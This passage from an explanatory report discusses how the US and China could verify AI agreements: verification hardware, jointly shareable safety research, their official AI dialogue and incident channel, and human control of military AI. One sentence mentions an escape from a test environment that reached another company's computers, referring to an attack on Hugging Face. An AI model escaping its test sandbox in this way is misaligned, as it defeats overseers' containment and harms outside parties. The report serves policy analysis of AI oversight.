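The first three agreements resemble older ones on nuclear energy and other sensitive technologies. Countries that pool resources usually do so in a joint institution, which can show them how it uses the money and equipment. The harder agreements require a government to prove that it applied a rule to a calculation, and older treaties offer little guidance on this. Weapons are the hardest case because they move, may carry their own computers, and belong to armies that don't want them examined.

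These ratings are cautious. Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better methods might sharply reduce the computing power needed. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. If any of these assumptions is wrong, verification should be easier.

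Verifying data centres still depends on years of serious effort. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Their request suggests that the effort was still at an early stage.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board considered verification mechanisms built into AI hardware for use between states. The most optimistic experts thought production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Negotiators therefore can't sensibly promise a date for a treaty that depends on this hardware. The same uncertainty affects AAL-4, the highest level of audit assurance.

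The board suggests starting with methods that need no new chips, such as reports from developers and tamper-evident records. Developers could notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies could check for that notice before renting out the computing power. A developer could avoid this check by using its own chips or renting some in a country outside the system. This system would give governments more information about companies that cooperate, but it would not catch a state that wanted to cheat.

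### Research that rivals can share

Rivals have developed verification methods together before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping arms control progress. They also mention that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident.

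Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks when judging which AI safety research could be shared between rivals. A joint project might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a participant a chance to do damage.

Research on verification methods is fairly well suited to cooperation between rival states, except where it involves sensitive chip designs or a participant could plant a hidden flaw. The parties can limit their work to facts that both already know, much as the Open Skies Treaty limited the cameras used on its surveillance flights.

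Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, also carry little risk, because they mostly record what both sides already know. States sometimes push for international standards that favour their own companies, but anyone who reads such a standard can see the bias.

Shared infrastructure is riskier. A joint computing centre for safety research could also train dangerous models, and connecting it to national systems might expose how those systems work. Joint evaluations can be riskier still, since a good test of whether a model can help to build a biological or nuclear weapon may contain secret weapons knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) therefore advises the United States and China against sharing specialised biological knowledge or the methods they use to try to get sensitive information out of models. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation on either infrastructure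 or evaluations.

Researchers have begun some of this work across the US-China divide. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways to develop verification tools that both countries would trust. They caution that some of these methods are much more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both governments accept will require more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

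Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing made a related case in August in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). Dong rejects the common advice to build trust before cooperating, because Cold War arms control did not wait for trust. To Beijing, evaluations built around American companies' closed models look inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge that nobody outside can check. Dong proposes that the two sides develop verification together, although they would still argue over where to set limits and whose test data to use.

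### The official talks

American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting went badly. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

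The Geneva channel ended when Donald Trump returned to office. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in Washington and Beijing about Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to discuss reviving the channel before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. After that summit, the Chinese government announced a new dialogue on AI.

On 20 September in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The proposal did not cover export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit a few days later, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November, according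 to Xinhua (*Urgent*, 2026).

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). He also hoped to exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Both are protocols, one of the areas Bucknall and colleagues consider less risky. The next round was set for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

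The incident channel still lacked important details in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold for reporting, neither government could show that the other had wrongly withheld an alert. For instance, a rule covering any escape from a test environment that reached another company's computers would have required an alert about the attack on Hugging Face.

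Another obstacle, according to Asia Society, is that the people who know how to test frontier models have little authority in either country. CAISI has the largest group of testing experts in the US government but can only make recommendations, while China has not clearly put any agency in charge of evaluating the risks. The two presidents can therefore agree on a dialogue without having anyone with both the expertise and the authority to turn it into working rules.

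Some American experts doubt that China wants such rules. Before a Trump–Xi summit, McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. If that prediction is right, it is a reason to insist on verification, because an agreement could not rely on good faith. But export controls could make verification harder, because a Chinese company that had obtained American chips illegally would have an incentive to leave them off the inspectors' register.

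After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The governments would first have to define a "major" military operation and decide whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved. Inspectors would then need to see how an army makes decisions in wartime, which both governments would be extremely reluctant to show a rival.
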